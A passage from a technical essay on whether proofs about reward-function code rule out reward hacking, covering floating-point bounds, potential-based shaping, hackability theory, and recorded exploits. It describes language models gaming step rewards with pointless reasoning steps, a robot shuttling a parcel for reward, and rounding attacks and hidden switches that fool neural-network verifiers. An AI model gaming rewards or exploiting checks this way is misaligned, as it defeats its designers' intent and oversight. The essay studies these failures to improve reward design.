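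The bounded rewards did not fully prevent exploitation. In a second pass through the data, the win rate of the version rescaled by minimum and maximum fell, while PAR's stayed fairly stable. With another model, Llama3.1-8B, and a training method called GRPO, PAR's reward kept rising while its win rate fell to about 62%. The original score did worse, with its win rate falling from about 68% to 52%.

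PAR also changes the specification. Suppose one policy always scores 2 points above the reference, while another scores 6 above it half the time and 1 below it otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 2.5 against 2, but the lower average PAR reward, about 0.63 against 0.88. A designer may prefer the steadier policy, but its higher ranking comes from the sigmoid, not from the original reward model.

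A range proof for the reward function may not cover the number that training uses. In this set-up, the training code subtracts a KL penalty at every token, and the penalty has no fixed limit. Fu and colleagues assume that the penalty coefficient is small enough when they derive their bound on the return.

A bound on the reward for each step can also allow a very large total. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward of at most 1 for each reasoning step, plus a reward for a correct answer. The model learned to write many short, pointless steps, and one such solution had a return of 146.42. Accuracy on a standard test was 11.2% after one pass through the data, compared with 30.6% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports the same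 pattern with other step-level rewards, which rose quickly as the outputs became repetitive and accuracy fell.

Gao and colleagues responded by bounding the total. One method subtracts a threshold from each step's reward and replaces any positive result with zero, so extra steps can never add to the return. The other pays the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_(K−2) − r_(K−1)) + r_(K−1) = r₁.

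The intermediate scores cancel, so the step rewards add up to the first score, which is at most 1, however long the solution is. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 31.4%, slightly above the result for correct answers alone.

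## What do these bounds imply about the policy that is trained?

A roundoff bound limits the error in one reward, but training compares returns, which are sums of many rewards. A short derivation extends the bound from a single reward to a return.

### From one step to the whole return

Suppose a robot follows policy π, and we score every step of the same run twice, once with the code and once with the exact formula. The states and actions are the same both times, because the environment's response does not depend on the reward. (This assumes that the policy does not take earlier rewards as an input.) If x_t is the reward function's input at step t, then

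J_fl(π) − J_real(π) = E[Σ γ^t · (R_fl(x_t) − R_real(x_t))].

If the roundoff bound holds at every step the policy can reach, each difference is at most ε in size, so

|J_fl(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ ε · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, rounding can change the return of any policy by at most 100ε.

Now let π_fl be the best policy under the code and π_real the best under the exact formula. The code gives π_fl at least as high a return as π_real, hence

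J_real(π_real) ≤ J_fl(π_real) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J_fl(π_fl) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J_real(π_fl) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

A policy that is optimal for the reward the code computes therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under the exact formula. The same bound holds for any two reward functions that differ by at most ε, whatever causes the difference. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) uses it to analyze a version of its learning algorithm that deliberately adds small random amounts to the rewards.

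If an episode lasts at most H steps, the sum has at most H terms, so the return changes by at most ε(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ), or Hε without discounting. For γ = 0.99, the multiplier on ε falls from 100 to about 87 with a limit of 200 steps, and to about 18 with a limit of 20. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a more general result for finite episodes that also allows the two environments to behave differently.

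### The delivery reward in four number formats

For distances already stored in the number format, the delivery reward has a bound of 2.5u per step, so the loss is at most 2 × 2.5u × 100, or 500u. The table includes bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits but about the same range as single precision. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning hardware may favour bfloat16 or even 8-bit formats.

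| Format | u | Loss if every step can have error 2.5u (500u) | Loss if only the last step can (200u) | Same, with every start at 10 m (20u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| double, 64-bit | 1.1 × 10^-16 | 5.6 × 10^-14 | 2.2 × 10^-14 | 2.2 × 10^-15 |
| single, 32-bit | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 3.0 × 10^-5 | 1.2 × 10^-5 | 1.2 × 10^-6 |
| half, 16-bit | 4.9 × 10^-4 | 0.24 | 0.098 | 0.0098 |
| bfloat16 | 3.9 × 10^-3 | 1.95 | 0.78 | 0.078 |

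In double precision, the loss is negligible. In half precision, the 500u bound is slightly larger than the 0.23 difference in return between prompt and half-speed delivery from 10 m, so it does not guarantee that the code ranks them correctly. In bfloat16, the bound exceeds the whole return of 1.737 for prompt delivery from 10 m, so it does not rule out that the code ranks standing still above prompt delivery.

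The 500u bound is too pessimistic, because it allows an error of 2.5u on every step. Only a step with the bonus can have an error that large, and on any other step the error is at most u. The bonus ends the episode, so if the robot collects it at step T, the return is wrong by at most

u · (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) + 2.5u · γ^T,

which never exceeds 100u. This reduces the loss to 200u. If every parcel starts 10 m from the door, the progress term is at most 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the loss is at most 20u. Even bfloat16 then ranks prompt delivery above slow delivery and slow delivery above none.

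The actual error can be much smaller than any of these bounds. In bfloat16, the ordinary reward of 0.05 becomes about 0.05005 and the final reward of 1.05 becomes 1.046875. Prompt delivery from 10 m therefore has a return of 1.7349 instead of 1.7366.

The table does not include errors from rounding the distances. Between 8 and 10 m, neighbouring bfloat16 distances are 6.25 cm apart. If the code must first round the distances to the format, the per-step bound rises to 21u and the loss to 4,200u, which is about 2.05 in half precision and 16.4 in bfloat16.

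### The bonus threshold

These figures hold if the code and the formula agree on whether the parcel is within 5 cm of the door. In double precision, the two disagree at one value of d, where the code adds the bonus and the formula does not. Using this error of 1 as ε would give a useless bound of 100 on the change in the return.

But the robot can collect the bonus only once per episode, so the disagreement can occur only once. It raises a policy's return under the code by at most p, the probability that an episode ends with the parcel at exactly that distance. The disagreement never makes the code's reward too low, so it cannot cause π_real to be undervalued. The loss is therefore at most 200u + p, with p calculated for π_fl. In the worst case p is 1, because a policy could stop the parcel at that distance every time. Writing `d < 0.05` in the code makes p zero.

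This argument fails if a separate test ends the episode. For example, the policy could earn the bonus at every step while the parcel is on the door sill.

### Which conclusions carry over to the code

If the exact returns of two policies differ by more than 2ε/(1 − γ), the code ranks the policies in the same order as the exact returns do. If the difference is smaller, the code may reverse the order. Suppose a parcel starts 1 m from the door and the code does every operation in bfloat16. The robot pushes the parcel to 0.5 m, stops it again just outside the bonus distance, and delivers it on the third step. The table compares two stopping points, both of which bfloat16 stores exactly.

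| Second stop | Exact rewards | Exact return | Rewards in bfloat16 | Return from these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 cm | 0.5, 0.4375, 1.0625 | 1.97448 | 0.5, 0.4375, 1.0625 | 1.97448 |
| 6.69 cm | 0.5, 0.4331, 1.0669 | 1.97444 | 0.5, 0.4336, 1.0703 | 1.97827 |

The exact formula very slightly favours stopping at 6.25 cm. The code favours 6.69 cm by about 0.004, mainly because it rounds the final reward up. A designer would hardly care which stopping point the robot learned.

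An action's optimal Q-value is the expected return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) restates two known results. If two reward functions differ by at most ε, their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). And if the best action's Q-value exceeds every alternative's by more than twice the error in the Q-values, the action with the highest estimated Q-value is the best one. So if every state has a best action that leads by more than 2ε/(1 − γ), the code and the formula have the same optimal policy, and rounding causes no loss.

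Theorems about R_real also hold for the computed reward, with a correction for rounding. For example, the step rewards that Gao and colleagues used cancel so that, in exact arithmetic, they add up to the first score, r₁. If the code computes each of K such rewards with an error of at most ε, the computed rewards add up to within Kε of r₁.

### What the bound leaves open

The derivation scores the same run twice, so it excludes any error in the simulator. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states a more general result, called the simulation lemma, for two environments whose transition probabilities also differ. The extra term is

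γ · ε_P · V_max / (2(1 − γ)),

where ε_P is the largest total difference in transition probabilities for any state and action, and V_max is a limit on the return. For the delivery reward, V_max is 150, so an ε_P of only 0.001 adds about 7.4. This is more than the loss in any row of the table of formats.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for simulators without randomness that measures the simulator's error as a distance instead of a difference in probabilities. The bound requires the reward to change gradually as the state changes, which the delivery reward doesn't do because it jumps by 1 at the threshold. The bound also limits how strongly the policy can react to changes in the state. If a small shift in the parcel's position persists unchanged to the next step and γ = 0.99, the policy's action may change by only about 0.01 units per unit of change in the state. A robot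 that steers a parcel toward a door would probably exceed this limit.

The bound also does not imply that training finds an optimal policy. If training produces a policy whose return under the code is η below the best possible, its return under the exact formula is at most η + 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best possible. Static analysis of the reward function limits ε but not η. Training could produce a robot that never touches the parcel even if the code had no rounding error.

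The bound also does not cover the arithmetic that the trainer performs on the rewards. For example, the trainer might keep an undiscounted running total in bfloat16. Once the total reaches 16, neighbouring numbers are 0.125 apart, so adding 0.05 leaves it unchanged. If a robot earned 0.05 on every step, its recorded total would stay at 16 from then on, however long it continued.

Many trainers also normalise returns by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose the robot makes one half-metre push from 5 m in each of three episodes and then stops, so every return is 0.1. In double precision, adding the three returns and dividing by 3 gives 0.10000000000000002. Each return is then about 1.4 × 10^-17 below the computed average, and the computed standard deviation is about the same size. All three normalised returns are therefore −1, as if every episode were worse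 than average. Trainers commonly add a small constant to the divisor, which prevents this.

### Verified neural networks

Research on neural networks shows what can go wrong when engineers apply a theorem about exact arithmetic to floating-point code without correcting for rounding. An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. A robustness verifier tries to prove that the classifier assigns the same class to every image within a certain radius of a given image. Most verifiers prove this for a network that computes in exact arithmetic.

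Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images for which such proofs were wrong in practice. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier designed either to prove robustness or to find a counterexample. The attack had three steps:

1. They adjusted an image's brightness until MIPVerify only just accepted it as robust.
2. They used MIPVerify to find an image within the radius that came very close to changing class.
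3. They made random changes of at most 2 × 10^-7 to small patches of this second image until rounding error changed its class.

Jia and Rinard found such pairs for several implementations of the same network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Each implementation rounded differently, so each needed its own search. When they could also choose the network's weights, they caused another verifier, CROWN, to give wrong results.

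More careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve this problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish a verifier that correctly bounds the exact network from one that correctly bounds the network as it runs on a particular machine. They built hidden switches into an image classifier, one of which used the calculation 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. Evaluated from left to right, this gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The network could therefore behave normally in one format, with 98.11% accuracy, and drop to 0.11% in the other.

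Other switches detected the order of additions. If a program adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it, the result is 512. If it adds the huge number first and subtracts it last, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. With one such switch, the network running in PyTorch on a graphics processor had 0.11% accuracy when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together.

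Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 images. Every verifier missed the precision switch and the hardest order switch, although that order switch did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried. They did not build a verifier that avoids the problem, but they note that standard methods of bounding a network's output would work if the machine always used the same known order, precision and rounding rules, and the verifier followed them.

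Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how much the top class's lead over another class can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the lead is greater than L times the radius, the top class cannot change within that radius in exact arithmetic.

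Murray found false certificates for three ordinary networks in single precision, but only at radii between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. He also searched ordinary 8-bit images at the standard radii for these networks, which are between 0.141 and 0.3, and found none. He then altered the networks. In the one that classifies handwritten digits, he added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. These changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic but greatly increase the rounding error. The network's accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For similarly altered networks on two other image sets, he found 204 and 370 false certificates.

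His remedy resembles the bound on returns. The certifier requires

lead > L · radius + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ limits the rounding error in the lead for the given image and E₂ limits it for every image within the radius. Comparing two policies also requires two corrections, one for the error in each return.

Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate he had found. On the digits, the share of images it certified fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. Measurements from a double-precision run of the same network raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. In half precision, the certifier could not certify any images. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

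### Rewards computed by a network

RLHF uses networks to compute rewards, and a real delivery robot might use a camera and a classifier to decide whether the parcel has arrived. If the network's score is the reward, rounding can change the reward by at most ε. If the network also scores each response only once, the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears, and the loss is at most 2ε. But if the robot receives a bonus depending on which class the network chooses, a tiny rounding error can change the class and so change the reward by the full bonus.

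Training a policy normally changes the inputs to the reward network, not its weights. In this respect it is closer to Jia and Rinard's attack on a fixed network than to Murray's alterations, which required somebody to tamper with the weights. Murray's results on unaltered networks suggest that rounding is unlikely to matter much for similar reward networks in single precision. The evidence is less reassuring for half precision and bfloat16.

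A network may also give the same response different scores depending on how many responses it processes together. R_fl is then not a single function, but the bound on the return still holds if ε covers every order of operations that may occur. Murray's bound for the sums inside a network covers every order, but his theory applies only to simple layered networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding. It doesn't apply to reward models based on language models, because they use functions that introduce rounding, such as exponentials.

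An engineer could instead run a general software verifier on the network's code. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 small programs, the largest containing networks with about 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%.

One of these programs tests SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which a designer might use to keep a reward between −1 and 1. In exact arithmetic, a larger x always gives a larger result. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. A robot with slightly more progress would therefore earn less reward, but only by about 6 × 10^-8.

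## Why can a reward with all three proofs still be gamed?

The delivery reward pays for progress towards the door and charges nothing for movement away from it. A robot can therefore push the parcel half a metre towards the door, push it back, and earn the same progress again. From 5 m, each push towards the door earns 0.5/5, or 0.1, and each push away earns 0. If the robot alternates forever, its return is

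0.1 · (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03.

Prompt delivery takes ten pushes and returns about 1.87. Shuttling also beats delivery from every other starting distance between 1 and 10 m.

The robot can do better still by pushing the parcel to 0.5 m from the door and shuttling there, which returns about 5.41. One more push would deliver the parcel and earn 1.1, but it would end the episode and forfeit further shuttling worth about 4.97. Anyone who watched only the first nine steps would think the robot was delivering the parcel.

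Rounding does not cause this flaw, because all of these figures come from the exact formula. The roundoff bound even guarantees that the code has the same flaw, because shuttling scores about 3.16 more than delivery and rounding cannot reverse a difference larger than about 5.6 × 10^-14.

Whether shuttling has a higher return than delivery also depends on the discount factor, which is not in the code. With γ = 0.9, the return from 5 m is about 0.53 for shuttling and about 1.04 for delivery.

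### A repair based on a potential

The obvious fix is to delete `max`, so that the robot loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Shuttling from 5 m then returns only about 0.05, which is still slightly more than the 0 for standing still, because each gain comes one step before the matching loss and is discounted slightly less.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that removes this distortion too. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising each state is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the state changes from s to s′. For the delivery task, a natural potential is −d/d0, which rises as the parcel approaches the door. The progress term becomes (d_prev − γd)/d0. The potential must be 0 once the episode has ended, so the last step earns d_prev/d0 plus the bonus:

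```python
def reward(d_prev, d, d0):
    if d <= 0.05:
        return d_prev / d0 + 1.0    # the episode ends here
    return (d_prev - 0.99 * d) / d0
```

A push from 5 m to 4.5 m now earns 0.109, and the push back costs 0.09. A derivation by Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what happens over a whole episode. If U is the discounted sum of the original rewards over N steps, the sum with shaping is

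U + Σ γ^t · (γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)) = U + γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving −Φ(s_0) and γ^N · Φ(s_N). The term −Φ(s_0) depends only on where the episode started. The term γ^N · Φ(s_N) vanishes if the final potential is 0, or if the episode goes on forever and the potential is bounded. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return. In the delivery task, that constant is d0/d0 = 1.

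| Behaviour from 5 m | Bonus alone | Original reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt delivery | 0.914 | 1.870 | 1.914 |
| delivery at half speed | 0.826 | 1.737 | 1.826 |
| standing still | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| shuttling forever | 0 | 5.025 | 1.000 |

Standing still and shuttling back and forth have the same return, as they do under the bonus alone. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes more generally that when a task gives reward only at the goal and the final potential is zero, all finite runs that miss the goal have the same return.

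According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the order of the policies stays the same even if the potential is a bad estimate. If a programmer gave the delivery potential the wrong sign, the robot would earn reward for moving the parcel away, but delivery from 5 m would still return −0.09 and shuttling −1. Training would probably take longer because the early rewards would encourage the robot to move the wrong way.

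The final potential matters much more. Grześ gives an example in which an episode can end in two places. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the designer leaves these potentials in place, then with γ = 0.99 the last step is worth 109.9 at the first and 990 at the second, so training favours the ending that gives no reward.

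Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any change that lacks this form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Deleting `max` is one such change, since (d_prev − d)/d0 equals the potential-based term minus 0.01 · d/d0. The difference is a small penalty on every step for the parcel's distance from the door, which the designer did not choose. Klassen (2016) adds in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, that potential-based shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, because it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount.

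The repair cannot correct flaws in the underlying reward. Suppose the direct route to the door takes ten pushes and knocks over a shelf, while a route around the shelf takes twelve. The repaired reward is 1.914 for the direct route and 1.895 for the longer one, so knocking over the shelf scores higher, as it would with the bonus alone.

### The same proofs for both versions

All three proofs succeed for both the original and the repaired code. The table uses the same input assumptions as before, with d0 in [1, 10], and the assumption that the code and the formula agree on the bonus.

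| Proof | Original reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exception-freedom | holds | holds |
| Roundoff bound | 2.5u | 21u |
| Range bound | 0 to 1.5 | about −0.495 to 1.55 |

The repaired version has a larger roundoff bound because it multiplies a distance of up to 10 m by 0.99. The stored constant and the product can each have a relative error of u, which together can add as much as 19.8u of error. Its range is also wider because the reward can be negative. An engineer who chose the version with the smaller bound and narrower range would therefore choose the one that rewards shuttling.

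The roundoff bound is still useful because it shows that the repair works in the code as well as in the formula. With ε = 21u, rounding can change the return of any policy by at most 2,100u, or about 2.3 × 10^-13 in double precision. In exact arithmetic, delivery from 5 m returns about 0.91 more than shuttling, so it also returns more in the code. None of the behaviours in the first table stops the parcel at the single distance where the code and the formula differ on the bonus. Rounding might break the tie between shuttling and standing still, but only by a similarly tiny amount.

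In half precision, the bounds no longer guarantee that the repair works, because twice the possible change in return is about 2.05, which exceeds the lead of 0.91. They do guarantee that the exploit still works under the original reward, where the corresponding figure is 0.24, well below shuttling's lead of 3.16.

### Hackability as a relation

Whether a pair of rewards is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues also depends on the environment and on a set of policies. The pair R₁, R₂ is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

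J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the intended reward and R₂ is the original delivery reward, then π can be shuttling and π′ can be prompt delivery. But the same pair of rewards is unhackable if the policy set contains only the first three behaviours in the table of returns.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and its owner values each room equally. A reward function that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks two choices in the opposite order from the owner. A reward function that counts only the attic can do so. It ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse.

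Because the definition compares two rewards, a simple argument shows that no proof about one of them can be enough:

1. Take any reward R whose code has some property, such as the three proofs, and suppose that R gives two policies different returns.
2. Let the intended reward be −R. It ranks these two policies in the opposite order.
3. R is therefore hackable with respect to this intention, although its code has not changed.

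So no property of the code alone can guarantee that a reward is safe for every intention, unless only constant rewards have that property. Constant rewards are the exception because they are unhackable whatever the designer intended.

Skalse and colleagues also prove a stronger result. Consider all policies that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. If two rewards are unhackable on this set and neither is constant across it, they must rank all the policies in the same order. The reason is that a return is a sum,

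J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s. J is thus a linear function of these counts. Since a small change to the policy's probabilities can shift the counts in any direction the environment allows, some shift will raise one return and lower the other, unless the two returns rise in exactly the same direction.

The effect is easiest to see with a robot that tosses a coin before it starts. Suppose the designer values prompt delivery at 1, half-speed delivery at 0.5 and no delivery at 0. The repaired reward ranks the three in the same order. Now add a robot that delivers promptly with probability 0.8 and otherwise stands still. The designer values this at 0.8, which is better than half-speed delivery. But its repaired return from 5 m is about 1.73, compared with 1.83 for half-speed delivery, so the pair is hackable.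 (A robot that makes one random choice at the start falls outside the set in the theorem, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for such policies.)

Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent gaming. Suppose the robot delivers promptly 99% of the time and follows one of the two disputed behaviours the other 1%. Both of the resulting policies come very close to the best possible return, but the reward still ranks the worse one higher. The theorem also covers almost deterministic policies.

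The result assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. It also doesn't hold for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, where there is always some unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking in practice, because training may never reach the policies that exploit it.

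### Which part of the error the proofs bound

For any policy, the gap between the intended return and the return that the code computes has two parts:

J_int − J_fl = (J_int − J_real) + (J_real − J_fl).

The roundoff bound limits the second part to ε/(1 − γ), but none of the three proofs limits the first.

If the bonus alone is the intended reward, the first part under the original formula is about −0.96 for prompt delivery from 5 m, −5.03 for shuttling and 0 for standing still. The second part is at most 2.8 × 10^-14 in size for any of them. Computing the reward in exact arithmetic would reduce the second part to zero, but shuttling would still have the highest return of the behaviours in the table.

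Under the repaired formula, the first part is −1 for every policy. That is still far larger than the rounding error, but it cannot change how any two policies compare. The harm comes when the gap differs from one policy to another.

For this reason, a bound on the gap at each step would not show whether the reward can be gamed either. With d0 = 5, the original reward never differs from the bonus by more than 0.1 in a step. Substituting 0.1 for ε in the earlier derivation gives a possible loss of 20, more than any return the robot can earn from 5 m. The repaired reward can differ from the bonus by up to 0.119 in a step, which gives a possible loss of 23.8, although its actual loss is zero. The calculation does not account for the differences cancelling over a run. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) add in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases a proxy differs from the true reward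 by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so no useful bound of this kind exists.

### Objections

One might object that nobody intends −R. Similarly, Laidlaw and colleagues say that training an agent on the negative of what one wants gives a bad result but is arguably not reward hacking, because the reward was never a reasonable proxy.

The argument also works with ordinary intentions. Suppose one company wants its parcels delivered, and another wants to find out how long its packaging survives being pushed around a warehouse floor. If both used the original delivery reward, the shuttling robot would do what the second company wants but fail the first. An analyser would produce identical proofs for both companies. To rule out implausible intentions, somebody has to say which ones are plausible, and that information has to come from outside the code.

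A better objection is that the definition is too strict, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it arguably is. A complicated policy that the designer would love but the reward ranks low also makes a pair hackable, even though training would be very unlikely to find it. They give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The coin-tossing robot is similarly harmless, since prompt delivery is the best policy under both the repaired reward and the designer's values.

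Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition that excludes such cases. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy representing ordinary behaviour visits. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes when cars drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked a motorway's on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left the other drivers stuck.

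This definition correctly separates the two delivery rewards. The base policy here is prompt delivery from 5 m, and the true reward is the bonus. If the time after delivery counts as steps with zero reward, the correlation between the original reward and the bonus is about 0.97. But the best policy under the original reward never delivers the parcel, so that reward is hackable. The repaired reward is not hackable, because its best policy is prompt delivery.

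Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much a policy improves on the base policy. With returns multiplied by 1 − γ, and with σ for the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy,

(J_int(π) − J_int(base))/σ_int ≥ (1/r) · [(J_R(π) − J_R(base))/σ_R − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the states and actions that π visits differ from those of the base policy. If a policy gains more on the proxy than it loses through this penalty, its true reward must have risen too. The limit applies only if π does nothing that the base policy never does. Prompt delivery never pushes the parcel away, so when it is the base policy, the limit gives no guarantee about shuttling.

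Training with this penalty worked well in the traffic simulation. The true reward there is the negative of total commute time, in thousands. It was −2.28 for the base policy, −57.38 after training on the proxy alone and −1.15 with the best setting of the penalty.

So the objection holds against the strict definition, but the proofs still don't rule out gaming. The correlation, the base policy's true reward and χ² all depend on the environment or on what the designer wants, so an analyser can't determine them from the reward function alone.

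The most ambitious response to this limitation is to verify more than the reward function. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a programme that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. They note that without a world model, one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and outputs. The same limit applies to anyone who analyses the reward function alone.

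For the delivery robot, the specification might require that, with probability at least 0.99, the parcel is within 5 cm of the door after 40 steps and no other object has moved by more than 1 cm. A shuttling policy would fail, as would one that knocks over the shelf. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system can satisfy its specification completely, so the robot has nothing to gain by optimising further once the parcel has arrived. If it were maximising reward instead, it would gain from every extra cycle that adds to its total reward.

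This would be a much stronger guarantee, but it still relates one formal statement to another. The robot's specification doesn't mention crushed parcels or people who need to use the door. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves list the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the main reasons AI safety is hard. They rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in every context. The delivery specification is at level 3 because it is a hand-written statement of a few tractable properties.

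They also answer the criticism that the world is too complicated to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, and every other approach to safety also depends on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. For example, if a model is wrong with probability at most 0.0001 at each step, a property proved for 200 steps holds in reality with probability at least 0.9999^200, or about 98%. But the 0.0001 figure is hard to justify, especially once training has led the robot into situations that nobody measured.

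### What would have to be proved instead

Even without a full specification, an engineer could prove that the reward contains no profitable cycle. For the delivery task, this means that from every starting distance, prompt delivery earns a higher return than any behavior without a delivery. The proof requires a model of how the parcel moves.

In a simple model, the parcel sits at a multiple of half a metre, and the robot can push it one place either way or leave it. A program can compute the best return from every position, with and without a delivery. For the original reward, starting from 5 m, it would find 5.41 without a delivery and 1.87 for prompt delivery, so the property fails. The engineer can see what is wrong by examining the policy that achieves 5.41.

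For the repaired reward, no search is necessary, because the cancellation that Grześ derived covers every policy and every starting distance. A policy that never makes a delivery has a return of exactly 1, while one that delivers at step T has a return of 1 + γ^(T−1). The roundoff bound extends this result to the code for any delivery that is not extremely slow.

The proof has its own assumptions, which the range assumptions for a single call of the reward function do not cover. In particular, the potentials cancel only if d_prev on each step equals d on the step before. Suppose the floor slopes, and the parcel rolls back half a metre after the simulator records d but before it records the next d_prev. Every push from 5 m to 4.5 m then earns 0.109, and the robot loses no reward when the parcel rolls back. Its return for pushing forever is 10.9. Each call still receives inputs within the assumed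 ranges.

Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, trace this kind of problem to the software engineer Michael Jackson's distinction between the world and the machine. A program that meets its specification achieves its purpose only if certain assumptions about the world also hold. They cite Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in 1993, killing two people, partly because the software relied on an assumption about how fast an aircraft's wheels turn on the ground. The assumption failed when the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway. They also cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs in the code, and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems.

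Guarantees for reward shaping also depend on assumptions about the trainer. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when these guarantees survive modern training methods, including those that normalise rewards. Even an ordinary setting can break them. The repaired code uses a discount factor of 0.99, and the potentials cancel only if the trainer uses the same value. If someone changes the trainer's value to 0.999 to make the robot plan further ahead, standing still at 5 m earns 0.01 per step, for a return of 10, while prompt delivery returns about 2.03. Pushing the parcel out to 10 m and leaving it there returns about 19. The programmer can prevent this by having the reward function read the discount factor from the trainer's settings.

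## Which recorded exploits would these proofs have caught?

The shuttling robot is invented, but researchers have recorded many real systems that scored highly in unintended ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly copies and varies candidate designs and favours those with high scores. The program that computes the scores, called a fitness function, plays the same role as a reward function.

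Lehman and colleagues distinguish misspecified fitness functions, which reward something other than what the experimenter wanted, from what they call unintended debugging, in which evolution exploits a fault in the simulator or other software. The three proofs do not detect a misspecified function. They can detect a software fault, but only if it is numerical and the analysis covers the code that contains it.

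These cases are selected anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of 90 submissions as a collection of "greatest hits", so the cases show what can happen but not how often. An engineer could not work out what share of exploits the proofs catch by counting the verdicts below.

### Overflow in a simulator

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for a system that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the braking pressure on them. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but evolution almost immediately produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The evolved programs applied enormous forces that overflowed the simulator's force calculation, which then sometimes gave a force of zero.

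A proof about the scoring formula alone would have succeeded, because zero is a valid force and a landing without stress should get a perfect score. An attempt to prove exception-freedom for the simulator would have failed at the force calculation and exposed the fault.

The proof would probably have needed to cover integer arithmetic to catch this fault. Lehman and colleagues call it a floating-point overflow, but they describe large numbers rolling over to zero, which is how fixed-size integers behave. Under IEEE 754, the force would have become infinite instead. Even a proof that covered integers might have succeeded if an engineer had assumed only ordinary braking pressures, and evolution would still have found the pressures outside that range.

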